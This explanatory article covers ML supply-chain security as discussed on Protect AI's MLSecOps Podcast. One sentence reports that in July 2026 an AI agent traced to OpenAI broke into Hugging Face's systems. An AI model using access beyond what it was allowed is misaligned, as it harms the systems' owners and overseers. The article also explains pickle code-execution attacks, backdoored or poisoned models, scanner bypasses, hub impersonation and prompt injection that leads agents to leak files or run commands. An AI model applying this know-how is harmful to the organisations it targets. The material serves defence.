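# Charlie McCarthy's MLSecOps Podcast on machine-learning supply-chain security and model files

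## The podcast, its host and the machine-learning supply chain

The MLSecOps Podcast was a security interview show that ran from 2023 to 2025. Protect AI, a Seattle company that sold security products for artificial intelligence, produced it. Charlie McCarthy led the show's listener community and hosted some episodes. MLSecOps is short for machine learning security operations, which means building security into each stage of making and running machine-learning systems. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an episode of Palo Alto Networks' Threat Vector podcast, Protect AI's co-founder and chief executive, Ian Swanson, recalled that the company helped coin the term as a play on DevSecOps, the practice of building security into ordinary software development. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, bought Protect AI in 2025.

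The show repeatedly covered the machine-learning supply chain, which is the data, models, code libraries and tools that an organisation takes from others to build an AI system. Any of these can carry a flaw, accidental or planted, to every organisation that uses it.

The podcast began as part of an online MLSecOps community, which Protect AI (2023) announced in a press release of 30 March. The community was to offer weekly podcasts, learning resources, events and a Slack workspace. The company listed supply-chain vulnerability first among the community's five subjects. The others were model provenance (the record of where a model came from and who changed it), governance and compliance, "trusted AI", and adversarial machine learning (the study of how attackers make models fail). Swanson presented the same five as the pillars of the field in *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*,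 an interview on the podcast of Snyk, another security company.

Three seasons followed. The first closed with a retrospective in September 2023, the second ended on 6 September 2024, and the third opened twelve days later. The latest episode, *Season 3 Finale*, came out on 21 July 2025, and the show does not appear to have resumed. In March 2026 Apple Podcasts listed the show as active from 2023 to 2025, with 58 episodes, or about one a fortnight, half the rate Protect AI had announced. The community outlasted the show. In February 2026 a Palo Alto Networks web page still linked to the community's events and advertised a 12 March livestream on flaws in AI pipelines.

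### McCarthy and the other hosts

McCarthy's title was MLSecOps Community Leader in the notes to the 2023 retrospective and MLSecOps Community Manager a year later. By spring 2025 a colleague, Madi Vorbrich, was hosting under that later title.

McCarthy presented the retrospective in two parts. The first, *AI/ML Security in Retrospect*, opens with McCarthy's introduction, which lasts just under two minutes, followed by clips from eight of the season's guests. Its themes were adversarial machine learning, supply-chain vulnerabilities and red teaming, in which a security team attacks its own systems to find weak points. The second part covered governance, provenance and trusted AI. These themes are listed in unsigned show notes that don't quote McCarthy, so they establish only that the supply chain came up in an episode McCarthy presented.

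McCarthy's other episodes tended to cover governance and the human side of security. They included conversations with Sander Schulhoff, who runs the teaching site Learn Prompting, about tricking language models through their prompts, and with Cari Miller of the AI Procurement Lab about how organisations should buy AI. In the podcast's *Season 2 Finale*, a compilation of clips, McCarthy and Alex Bush interview the Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal about the European Union's AI Act. McCarthy also interviews three colleagues about huntr, Protect AI's programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software and model files.

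People other than McCarthy hosted most of the episodes relevant to the supply chain. They included Daryan Dehghanpisheh, a co-founder of Protect AI; Diana Kelley, its chief information security officer; and Dan McInerney, its lead threat researcher. McInerney interviewed the security specialist Sierra Haex in *AI Vulnerabilities*. Keith Hoodlet of the security firm Trail of Bits was the guest on *From Pickle Files to Polyglots*, but the episode's notes don't name the host.

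The table follows the episode notes of The MLSecOps Podcast. The notes for the 13 March and 13 May 2024 episodes don't name a host, so for those episodes the table lists as host the person who asks the questions in the season 2 clips.

| Date | Host | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Charlie McCarthy | Clips of eight season 1 guests | Retrospective, part 1 |
| 28 November 2023 | Badar Ahmed, Daryan Dehghanpisheh | Drew Farris, Edward Raff (Booz Allen Hamilton) | Managing the risk of attacks on models |
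| 6 February 2024 | Diana Kelley | Omar Khawaja (Databricks) | AI risk, including data as supply chain |
| 13 February 2024 | Chris King | Nick James (WhitegloveAI) | Governance and checks before release |
| 15 February 2024 | Dehghanpisheh, Dan McInerney | Sandy Dunn | Language models, AI bills of materials |
| 29 February 2024 | Dehghanpisheh, Martin Stanley (US cybersecurity agency CISA) | Gary Givental (IBM), Kaleb Walton (FICO) | Data integrity, third-party tools |
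| 13 March 2024 | McCarthy | McInerney, Marcello Salvati, Madison Vorbrich (Protect AI) | huntr |
| 13 May 2024 | Dehghanpisheh | Ron F. Del Rosario (SAP) | In-house and third-party models |
| 17 June 2024 | McInerney, Salvati | Adrian Wood (Dropbox) | Attacks on and through machine learning |
| 3 July 2024 | Ahmed, Kelley | Chris Van Pelt (Weights & Biases) | Tracking how a model was made |
| 7 November 2024 | McCarthy | Cari Miller (AI Procurement Lab) | Buying AI systems |
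| December 2024 | Protect AI colleagues, not McCarthy | None in the notes | Vulnhuntr (a tool for finding flaws in code), model file risks |
| February 2025 | McInerney | Sierra Haex | Supply chains, language models, agents |
| April 2025 | Not in the notes | Keith Hoodlet (Trail of Bits) | Pickle files, hidden supply-chain risks |

The recorded views on unsafe model files are mostly those of McInerney, Salvati and the guests. McCarthy built the audience for those conversations and chose some of the show's other subjects, but hosting the show does not imply agreement with every opinion voiced on it.

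### Protect AI's commercial interest

Protect AI sold products to address the dangers that its podcast described. One of them, Guardian, scanned models for unsafe content, and the notes for many episodes promoted Guardian, huntr and the company's open-source tools. One copy of the notes to the season 2 finale promotes Radar, a risk-management product, while the show's own page for the same episode promotes Guardian and a newer product, Recon, instead. Protect AI evidently revised old notes as its product range changed, so the Guardian advert under the September 2023 retrospective may be a later addition. A Protect AI sales brochure also listed the podcasts and huntr near an invitation to book a demonstration.

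Promotion sometimes entered the conversation itself. Nick James recommended security checks at each step before a release and added that he believed Protect AI had products for this. Chris King, Protect AI's head of product and the host of that episode, responded with the example of ModelScan, the company's free tool for inspecting model files. Salvati said "Pat ourselves on the back there" after Adrian Wood told him and McInerney that the supply-chain part of Wood's catalogue of attack techniques included a lot of their work.

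This commercial interest does not make the warnings false. ModelScan was free and open source, and several guests came from large companies with systems of their own to defend. The interest matters more for emphasis, because a company that sells model scanning has reason to dwell on the dangers a scan can catch and say less about the rest. Claims about how common or serious an attack is therefore need support from someone who doesn't sell scanners. *Position*, a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning about the supply chain of openly available models, provides that support for the broad claim. It argued that the risks are significant and that attackers have already exploited some of them.

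On 28 April, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced an agreement to buy Protect AI, and on 22 July, one day after the season 3 finale, it reported that it had completed the purchase. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the sale ended the podcast. Protect AI's technology, including model scanning, went into Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security platform, and Swanson became the vice president in charge of that product. He told Threat Vector that the integration took two and a half months.

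McCarthy's public work in the last months before the sale was mostly writing. Between 26 March and 22 April 2025, Protect AI's blog ran five posts by Kelley and McCarthy (2025) on AI that is "secure by design". CISA promotes this principle, which makes a product's maker responsible for its security from the start. In the opening post, *The Evolution of AI Security*, Kelley and McCarthy argued that security staff need real authority over what a company invests in and develops first, not just approval from executives. They also wanted layered defences, so that a system keeps its integrity when one measure fails. This is McCarthy's clearest written position, and it is more about authority within a company than about model files.

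In November and December 2025, Palo Alto Networks published three articles by Sethi and Clark (2025) on its site with the same or nearly the same titles as posts in that series, but the titles alone do not show how much of the text is shared. There is little public record of McCarthy's own work after the sale. *Charlie McCarthy*, an April 2026 profile on the people-search site Happenstance, lists McCarthy as formerly of Palo Alto Networks and running a marketing and AI consulting practice in Seattle. The profile dates one of the blog posts two weeks too early, so its other details may also be wrong.

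### Where other people's work enters an AI system

Suppose an insurer wants software that sorts customers' letters into claims, complaints and queries. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so the insurer's engineers start with someone else's. They get it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face, one such hub, alone held over two million models in January 2026, by Swanson's count.

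The download is the first point of entry, and it brings in more than one party's work. The model's makers chose its design and training data, but someone else may have uploaded the file. Edward Raff, chief scientist at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, said on the show in November 2023 that large language models are so expensive to train that many companies will end up using the same few. An attacker who corrupts one of those models reaches everyone who uses it. Raff said machine learning might someday have its own version of SolarWinds, the 2020 case in which intruders hid a back door in a software company's updates to get into its customers' networks. *Position* lists replacing a model with malware among the supply-chain risks, so within two years researchers were treating Raff's general worry as a present problem.

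Next the engineers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the job they want it to do. They have too few labelled letters of their own, so they add a public collection from the web, compiled by strangers. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, told Kelley that models are made from data just as applications are made from code, so a company should care as much about where its data came from as about where its model came from. By that reasoning, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a training set to change what the model learns, is a supply-chain attack, though Khawaja admitted that until recently he had treated the two as separate.

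Ron F. Del Rosario, who led AI security for a division of the software company SAP, said he had seen developers at other companies train models on public material from GitHub and similar sites without vetting it, even though a stranger could alter it at the source. He gave no figures, so his account does not show how widespread the practice is.

The insurer's engineers also need tools to do the training: code libraries, a notebook program to work in, and perhaps MLflow, an open-source program for keeping track of models and training experiments. Volunteers and other companies wrote all of this software. Discussing newly discovered flaws in MLflow, Gary Givental of IBM said that if the tool that handles the models is open to attack, every model that passed through it is suspect too. He thought the field resembled the early days of DevSecOps, when developers trusted third-party libraries without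 checking them.

Finally, the insurer deploys the model with an open-source server program, which loads it and answers requests from the company's other systems. That program has its own authors and chain of libraries, so by this stage the insurer has written very little of what it is running.

Del Rosario separated teams that build a model themselves from teams that rent one from a provider such as OpenAI or Amazon, and he thought they face different risks. A company that only sends requests to a rented model never opens a model file, but it depends on the provider to have been careful with data, tools and files that the company cannot inspect.

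Companies may also underestimate how many models they use. Swanson said that security chiefs typically guess 100 to 150 when the true figure is in the tens of thousands. At one top-ten bank, he said, the security team guessed hundreds while the AI teams counted about 93,000. These are anecdotes from someone with a product to sell, and he did not explain whether each new version of a model counts as another model. Even if the bank's count is heavily inflated, though, its security team's guess would still be far too low.

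The insurer's model has to move between these stages as a file. Chris Van Pelt, a co-founder of Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking model training, described the end product of all the engineers' work as one big file of numbers that somebody then deploys. Serialization saves a program's object, such as a trained model, to a file, and deserialization loads it back. The insurer's engineers deserialize a stranger's file on the first day, when they open their download, and the server deserializes their own file each time it starts. Some formats, such as pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, can run code as the file loads.

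## Why loading a model file can run code, and what scanners catch

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries them out in order as it loads the file, keeping the unfinished pieces on a stack, where the last item added is the first one used. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) counted 68 kinds of instruction. Most are routine, such as making a list or adding an item to it. Six can lead to code running because they fetch a function or class from Python's libraries or call one.

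Pickle needs such instructions because its purpose is to save any Python object, including types that a programmer made up that morning. To show how an object of a new type should come back, the programmer can write a method called `__reduce__`, which names a function and the values to feed it. Pickle copies both into the file, and Python calls the function on loading. Nothing in the format requires that the function rebuild anything. This harmless class names Python's `print` function instead:

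```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This file just ran code.",))
```

In one of pickle's older versions, and leaving out some housekeeping, Python saves a `Greeting` object as five instructions.

| Instruction | What Python does on loading |
|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Finds the built-in function `print` and puts it on the stack |
| BINUNICODE | Puts the message on the stack |
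| TUPLE1 | Wraps the message up as a list of one argument |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with that argument, and the message appears on the screen |
| STOP | Ends the load and returns whatever `print` gave back, which is nothing |

Anyone who loads this file sees the message, although they only asked Python for an object. They don't need a copy of the `Greeting` class, since the file refers only to `print`, which every installation of Python has. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs operating-system commands, and those commands would have all the permissions of the person who loaded the file.

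PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, puts a pickle file inside the archive it saves, so loading a PyTorch model can also run hidden code. The victim may not notice, because the model can still work normally. In *ModelScan*, a post for the security institute SANS, McRee (2025) added a command to a working PyTorch model that classifies text as positive or negative. Loading the model displayed his own Google Cloud credentials, and the model then classified text as well as before. This is called a model serialization attack, in which someone hides code in a saved model and the code runs when someone else loads it.

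A scanner has to distinguish dangerous function calls in a pickle file from safe ones. Banning all calls would stop the attack, but it would also stop most harmless models from loading, because PyTorch uses function calls to rebuild a model's arrays of numbers.

### How ModelScan reads a file

Protect AI's ModelScan checks a model file without carrying out its instructions. The company's *Announcing ModelScan* explains that the tool reads the file's contents into memory and searches them for operations known from serialization attacks. It covers pickle and the H5 and SavedModel formats used by the Keras and TensorFlow libraries. In McRee's test, ModelScan found no issues in the original model. In the altered copy, it found a call to `system`, the function that passes commands to the operating system, and rated the finding Critical.

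ModelScan rates a function by what it could do, not by what the file's creator intended. A command that displays a harmless line of text would need the same `system` call as one that steals passwords.

Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, gives reasons for its ratings. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) shows a sample that Fickling labelled "likely overtly malicious" because it imported an unsafe function and computed a value it never used. The unused value is weaker evidence, but it helps an analyst see what the import was for, since a benign file has little need to compute a value and discard it.

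Protect AI recommended scanning a model before anyone works on it, after training, and before deployment. For the insurer's letter-sorting model, the second scan would look for code that a compromised training tool had added, and the third would look for tampering in storage.

### Flaws in the loading software and models trained to misbehave

A malicious pickle file uses pickle as designed, while other crafted files exploit a programming mistake in the software that opens them. Protect AI's huntr programme calls such a mistake a model file vulnerability. huntr's *A Technical Deep Dive* asks researchers who report one to explain how someone could manipulate the file, give steps to reproduce the problem, and assess the damage. huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* credits one of its researchers, Mevlüt Akçam, with finding a flaw in Keras that let a malformed model file run code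 as soon as someone loaded it.

A model file can be dangerous even if its format holds no code. GGUF, a format people often use to run language models on their own computers, stores numbers and descriptive data. *Bleeding Llama*, an article on the security site msuiche.com, describes a GGUF file whose header declares more numbers than the file contains. The loading program relies on the header, reads past the end of the data and leaks whatever lies next to it in memory. A search for dangerous function calls would find none in that file. A scanner can catch it only if someone has already discovered the flaw and written a check for that inconsistency. The lasting remedy is to fix the loading program.

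Two of the podcast's episodes dealt with flaws of this sort, though judging by the show's notes, McCarthy hosted neither. Madison Vorbrich hosted one of them, *AI Security*, in December 2024, with Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati as guests. They mainly discussed Vulnhuntr, a Protect AI tool that uses language models such as Claude to find flaws in source code. According to the notes, they also discussed huntr's expansion into model file vulnerabilities. The subjects are related because a tool that reads source code can find the mistake in a program that loads model files, while ModelScan examines only the files themselves. The notes do not quote either guest on how serious or common such flaws are.

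Robbe Van Roey, who leads offensive security at Toreon, was the guest on The MLSecOps Podcast's July 2025 episode, *How Red Teamers Are Exposing Flaws in AI Pipelines*. According to the episode notes, which list no host, he explained how he found ways to run code on other people's machines through BentoML, a program for serving models, and LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The notes also list unsafe model serialization as one of his topics but don't include his advice on it.

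*BentoML Allows Remote Code Execution (RCE) via Insecure Deserialization*, a GitHub security advisory from April 2025, describes a version of BentoML that passed data from incoming web requests straight to pickle. Anyone who could reach the server could run code on it without a password. The attack involved no model file for ModelScan to inspect, so an organisation could have scanned every model it owned and still been vulnerable.

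Software from large companies has had similar problems. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, reported that an NVIDIA library for recommendation systems loaded checkpoints (saved model states) unsafely, which could let an attacker take full control of the machine. A scanner might have caught a malicious checkpoint, but only if someone had scanned the file before the library opened it.

A model can also do harm even if its file contains no code and its loader has no flaws. Suppose someone trains the insurer's letter-sorting model to file every letter containing a certain phrase as a routine query. That behaviour comes from millions of ordinary-looking numbers. ModelScan looks for unsafe operations, and the file contains none, so it would report no issues. Finding the problem requires testing how the model behaves, or knowing reliably who trained it and on what data.

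Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) introduced Sleepy Pickle, which joins the two attacks by using code in the pickle file to alter the model as it loads. It targets the people who use the model more than the machine it runs on. A scanner may spot this code in the original file, but if an engineer loads the model and saves the altered weights in a new file, the bad behaviour remains after the code is gone.

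### How well the scanners work

The most direct test of scanning as a company would use it is *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), from SANS. Nice asked whether a scan could serve as a "certification gate", the check a stranger's model must pass before entering a company's internal store. He built a set of clean models, saved them in three common ways, and made poisoned copies using several types of dangerous instruction. He then ran four tools that inspect a file without loading it: Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan (an older open-source scanner), and pickletools (a module that comes with Python and lists a pickle file's instructions).

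The tools could detect the code Nice had planted, but their results differed. Some flagged clean models, and others missed poisoned models in certain file formats. Nice concluded that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is unreliable. Speaking to Johannes Ullrich on SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Friday, May 1st, 2026*, he suggested running several tools and comparing their results, and said he was already doing this with healthcare clients. This should catch more attacks, but if any one tool can block a model, the company also has to deal with every tool's false alarms.

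Ohayon and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face and judged 79 of them malicious after converting the files' instructions to readable Python. They also used 337 files from another research team, 82 of them malicious. The table shows the results for both collections. ClamAV is an ordinary antivirus program. SafePickle is the team's own detector, and the table uses the version that performed best on the 727 files they collected.

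| Tool | Malicious files caught, own collection | Harmless files passed, own collection | Malicious files caught, other team's | Harmless files passed, other team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 0% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Fickling | 57.1% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 57.1% |
| ClamAV | 3.8% | 99.9% | 26.8% | 99.2% |
| SafePickle | 87.5% | 96.9% | 85.9% | 96.2% |

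ModelScan's perfect detection rate means little because it also scored zero in the next column, as would a program that called every file malicious without opening it. ModelScan does pass some files, though, including McRee's clean model. The zero may partly be because Ohayon and colleagues counted an issue of any severity as a detection. A company that blocked only Critical findings might see fewer false alarms, but the researchers did not test that rule. These rates also depend heavily on which files are scanned, as PickleScan's swing from 0% to 92.6% shows.

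Most scanners raise false alarms because they check which functions a file names but not how it uses them. Python's `getattr`, which fetches a property of an object, is useful to attackers, but it also appears in a settings file that Hugging Face's popular transformers library saves automatically. A scanner that flags `getattr` therefore flags many harmless files. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the files marked unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms, though any single percentage is less certain than the explanation for why they happen. People who see that many false alarms will probably learn to ignore warnings, including the few that are correct.

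SafePickle looks at how often each type of instruction occurs in a file and ignores the names. It balanced the two errors better than the other tools did, but it still missed one in eight malicious files in its designers' own collection, which is too many for it to be the only safeguard. Ordinary antivirus software did far worse, which largely supports Protect AI's claim that such software does not detect serialization attacks.

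Most of the files in these tests were not designed to defeat a particular scanner. Attackers can study PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, because its code is public. On 2 December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three critical flaws that could let a malicious model get past PickleScan. PickleScan and PyTorch sometimes interpreted the same file differently, and PickleScan's list of dangerous functions was incomplete. JFrog, which sells its own scanner, had reported the flaws in June, and PickleScan's maintainer fixed them in September. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* covers four other flaws from the same year, and Cisco noted that many reported problems in pickle scanners are ways to evade detection.

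JFrog's findings concern only PickleScan, but ModelScan may have related weaknesses, since Protect AI acknowledged that PickleScan heavily influenced its design. JFrog advises treating a model as unsafe if a scan fails for any reason. That advice applies to any scanner, because users can easily mistake an error message for a pass.

Attackers can also exploit differences in how programs read a file by using a polyglot, which is valid in two or more formats at once. A scanner may examine one set of contents while PyTorch loads another. The title of Keith Hoodlet's April 2025 episode mentioned polyglots, and his employer, Trail of Bits, had added detection of polyglot PyTorch files to Fickling a year earlier. The episode notes also list prompt injection, bias testing and compliance as topics, but they do not record what Hoodlet recommended about model files.

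*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from his employer Trail of Bits, describes replacing Fickling's list of forbidden functions with a list of permitted ones, so that it rejects anything unfamiliar. In the company's tests, the new version caught every malicious file and passed 99% of safe ones. JFrog defends lists of forbidden functions, arguing that strict lists of permitted ones slow developers down until they switch the check off. A 1% rejection rate would answer most of that objection if it holds up on other people's files. Ohayon and colleagues got much poorer results from Fickling, but they describe it as a tool that issues rule-based warnings, so they may have run its older checks. Trail of Bits still advised people to avoid pickle where they can.

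### Safetensors and restricted loading

Hugging Face created safetensors to make that possible. A safetensors file begins with a description of each array in the model, including its name, size and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the `Greeting` trick doesn't work. It holds only the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. That code is usually in a well-known library, but if it comes from the same stranger as the weights, the user is still running a stranger's code.

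Protect AI said much the same when it launched ModelScan. It first advised people to "adopt safe formats that do not store any code", which it said would prevent the attack, and offered the scanner for those who could not switch. That is a notable concession from a company that sells scanning, and the evidence on false alarms and missed files suggests the advice is sound.

People who must use pickle can restrict what it does when loading a file. PyTorch has a weights-only option that allows only the few operations needed to rebuild arrays. Users once had to turn it on. By February 2025, McRee reported, PyTorch was moving away from unrestricted loading as the default, and users now have to turn the protection off deliberately. Many users have a reason to do so, because the restricted loader rejects about 15% of the pickle files on Hugging Face, according to a figure cited by Ohayon and colleagues.

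When Ullrich asked about weights-only loading, Nice was sceptical and answered that weights stored in a pickle file can still have code attached. That is true of the file, but the restricted loader is designed to block such code. Ullrich made the stronger point that PyTorch has had flaws that allowed code to run even with the restriction on. Restricted loading is much safer than ordinary loading, but it still depends on the loader handling hostile instructions without a mistake, a risk that safetensors avoids by storing no instructions in the file.

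Safetensors is widely used but far from universal. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face in the two quarters before their February 2026 paper. The pickle count may overstate how many models store their weights in pickle, because it can include small settings files that accompany weights in another format. Ohayon and colleagues still expect pickle to last, since it is part of Python, handles any object and is deeply integrated into existing libraries.

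## Trust in open-source tools and public model hubs

In March 2024, on The MLSecOps Podcast episode *AI Threat Research*, Charlie McCarthy asked three Protect AI colleagues which attacks on machine-learning systems a company should worry about. Dan McInerney and Marcello Salvati checked the reports that researchers sent to huntr, and Madison Vorbrich ran huntr's community. McCarthy said the show had often discussed whether particular attacks were practical, and asked which risks were practical and which were the most common or damaging.

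McCarthy later divided the risks into two groups. The first comes from employees using AI tools, sometimes without their employer's knowledge. If the insurer's staff paste customers' letters into a public chatbot, for example, the insurer needs to know what data they are sharing. The second affects companies that build and deploy AI, many of which use open-source parts that can contain vulnerabilities. If the insurer's engineers build a letter-sorting model, the insurer needs to know which outside components they are using. Salvati and McInerney mostly talked about companies that build AI.

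### Supply chains, web tools and prompt injection

Salvati put supply-chain attacks first because an organisation can't control them. He said a company could keep an inventory of its software, restrict what its machines send to the internet and run its own systems perfectly, yet still receive a compromised part from outside. He gave no figures on how often such attacks happen. He also understated the value of his own precautions, since restricting outgoing connections can stop malicious code from reporting back to an attacker.

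McInerney expected attackers to target the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model. Salvati had already found a flaw in FastAPI, a library for building such interfaces, that could let an attacker knock a service offline. McInerney thought customers were worrying about the wrong thing. On most calls, he said, they first asked what would happen if they introduced a language model. They had heard about prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. "You're not going to get your network hacked through your LLM," he told McCarthy, and Salvati added that this held unless the company had "really messed up somewhere".

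McInerney was also concerned about the small web tools that machine-learning engineers install to work faster. Many began as side projects, and their developers published them without professional security testing. He didn't blame the developers, since anyone who stops to test may lose the market to a faster rival. But an intruder who got in through one of these tools could move through the network to the accounting department.

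Salvati's and McInerney's answers overlap because the tools McInerney described are also part of the supply chain. Salvati's argument covers components that someone has deliberately corrupted, while McInerney was mainly talking about software with accidental flaws.

McInerney's main remedy was the penetration test, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. He suggested giving the testers a machine-learning engineer's standard laptop to see how far they could get. He thought banning the engineers' tools was unrealistic, so he would let the engineers install whatever they needed for a week, test it all, and then decide what to keep. He admitted that he and Salvati might be biased in favour of penetration testers. He also saw some use in tests that try to trick the model itself, but doubted that they would find the most likely way in.

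Salvati wanted an inventory of what software runs where, though he said organisations rarely know even what is on their laptops. The inventory has to come first, since nobody can test or repair a tool they don't know about. He also recommended "zero trust", which means a network doesn't trust a user or machine just because it is already inside.

The third remedy was bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. At the time, the bounty platform huntr covered more than a hundred open-source projects, and Salvati estimated that 99% of what was on it was ordinary network services and web applications. It did not yet pay for attacks on models. Researchers look for flaws where someone will pay for them, so huntr's record is weak evidence for McInerney's ranking.

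McInerney also said that maintainers fixed nearly all the flaws huntr reported, though they weren't obliged to. But other researchers, in a poster presented at a security conference in 2025, found that about half of the flaws with a severity rating in open-source AI projects on GitHub remained unfixed after disclosure. Those projects may differ from huntr's, but a company shouldn't assume that a reported flaw has been fixed.

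### How the ranking looks in 2026

McInerney's best evidence came from Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many computers. According to Protect AI's *ShadowRay*, McInerney and Sierra Haex found several serious flaws in Ray in less than an hour. Haex found the key one, which let an attacker run code through Ray without logging in. Ray's developers quickly fixed most of the flaws but classed the reports as informational, because they considered the behaviour part of Ray's design. The security company Oligo later discovered that attackers were using flaws from this research in a real campaign.

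The Ray example supports McInerney's case for penetration tests, since two people found in an hour what many professional vulnerability scanners had no check for. It also shows that bug reporting is limited when developers regard a danger as part of the design, because users then have to protect themselves, for instance by keeping the tool off the open internet.

Haex and McInerney discussed Ray and untested model files on the podcast on 24 February 2025. The podcast's notes do not quote Haex on either subject. In *ShadowRay*, Haex argued that open development helps security because outside researchers can find bugs and work with the developers to fix them.

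Later findings also include flaws in ordinary software. Pwn2Own, Trend Micro's contest for finding flaws in widely used products, added an AI category in 2025 (Trend Micro, 2026). Contestants that year found a critical memory flaw in Redis, a database program, and a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that could give an attacker extra permissions. Neither attack required knowing how a model learns. The results show what skilled people can break, but they don't show which attacks companies suffer most.

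McInerney's dismissal of prompt injection is less convincing now. He was thinking of a customer-service chatbot, which can embarrass its owner but has little power to act. Companies now give AI agents access to files, email and programs, so a planted instruction can lead an agent to send out a document or run a command. Salvati partly anticipated this in the same episode, predicting that organisations would connect AI to more and more systems, perhaps even surgical robots.

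For a company building on open-source tools, untested software still deserves the attention McInerney and Salvati wanted to give it. If the company also runs agents that read strangers' text and can act on its systems, prompt injection is a top security priority alongside the supply chain.

### Givental's comparison with Log4j

Two weeks before the huntr episode, Daryan Dehghanpisheh and Martin Stanley interviewed Gary Givental of IBM and Kaleb Walton of FICO, the credit-scoring company, for The MLSecOps Podcast's *Securing AI*. Givental compared using ready-made models to using Log4j, a free library that records what a Java program is doing. Developers widely adopted Log4j because it worked well, and few inspected it. In 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers run code on servers that used Log4j.

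Givental thought people were extending the same trust to models and to tools such as MLflow. He said they trusted a model whether it came from a "reputable vendor" such as Hugging Face or from an unknown person who had made something clever. The comparison works for MLflow, whose flaws were mistakes that an update could fix, but less well for a malicious model, because its maker intends harm and will not fix it.

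He also thought models were harder to vet than ordinary libraries, since someone has to understand an algorithm fairly well to judge whether it is safe. Dehghanpisheh, whose company sold such tools, saw this as a reason for new ones, including scanners for models and software for tracing how a company uses them. The scanner tests only partly support him, because the specialised tools made many mistakes.

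Walton would start with companies' existing software security measures and then add protections for AI. He found people harder to change than the technology. Researchers who build models often work in notebooks, programs for running code a piece at a time, without the security checks that professional developers use. He said that when security staff mention those checks, the researchers "don't even know what you're talking about". He wanted researchers and security staff to work together early enough to understand each other's difficulties.

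Givental had a related worry that security controls slow data scientists down. He proposed a protected workspace where they could access the data they needed without having to argue for permission each time. This would also help with downloaded models, because engineers with a convenient, safe place to open a stranger's file are less likely to open it on their own laptops.

Hugging Face hosts models, but other people make and upload most of them, so the company's reputation as a vendor doesn't guarantee that a particular file is safe. Even if the company protects its servers well, an impostor may upload a file under someone else's name, or an honest uploader may pass on a file that another person has corrupted.

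In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) traced the agent to OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Who is behind the account

Adrian Wood, who tests Dropbox's defences by attacking them, showed how easily someone can misuse a company's name on a model hub. He described his method in spring 2024 in ITSPmagazine's *Confused Learning*, an interview with him and his Dropbox colleague Mary Walker. That June he appeared with McInerney and Salvati on The MLSecOps Podcast's *Practical Offensive and Adversarial ML for Red Teams*. The episode's notes list supply-chain attacks and data leaks through malicious models among its subjects.

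Wood registered organisations on Hugging Face in the names of Dropbox and other companies that ran bug bounties. Employees found these pages, assumed their employer ran them and asked to join. Wood let them in and gave them permission to upload. As administrator, he could then add malware to a model that an employee had uploaded, or upload his own model that staff would want to try. When someone at the company loaded it, his code ran among the systems that train the company's models. Those systems often have access to its most sensitive data.

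From there Wood could also reach the company's internal store of models. He altered a language model to give a false answer to a factual question, which he found surprisingly easy. His example was a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Such a change would be hard to spot, and Wood thought most companies weren't checking for it.

In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, Wood, writing as 5stars217 (2024), called this impersonation the most effective way he had found to get malicious models in front of people. At the time, anyone could use any email address to create an organisation under any unused name. Hugging Face then sent the invitations from its own address, which made them look official. Wood proposed requiring an organisation's founders to have an email address at the matching company. He also wanted owners of popular models to use two-factor login, because he expected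 real criminals to take over established accounts.

He was less concerned that malicious files existed, since nobody would run most of them. His view deserves some weight because he had carried out the attack himself and did not sell scanners. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warned of the same trick and noted that attackers had long used lookalike names on the public Python and JavaScript package registries.

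The figure of 1,574 suspected lookalike models on Hugging Face comes from a study that researchers at two Chinese universities presented in Trondheim in June 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded. Only 10.4% of the suspected lookalikes, about 164, showed suspicious or harmful characteristics, so the 1,574 are names to investigate rather than confirmed attacks. The researchers also found 302 organisations with lookalike names, of which 4.8%, about 14, showed explicit malicious intent. Their search for models would have missed imitations of any model outside the top 100.

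Even someone who uses a model's exact name can download the wrong file. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that when an owner deletes an account, someone else can register the same account name and recreate the model's old address. Software that fetches the model by name alone will then download the new account holder's file. Unit 42 told Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the problem but said the core issue remained. The insurer could avoid it by keeping its own copy of the model its engineers had checked, instead of downloading it again each time.

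Popularity doesn't reliably show that a model is safe, either. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) exposed a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The repository copied OpenAI's model card, the document that describes a model's purpose, training and limits, almost word for word. It also included a script, supposedly for loading the model, that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

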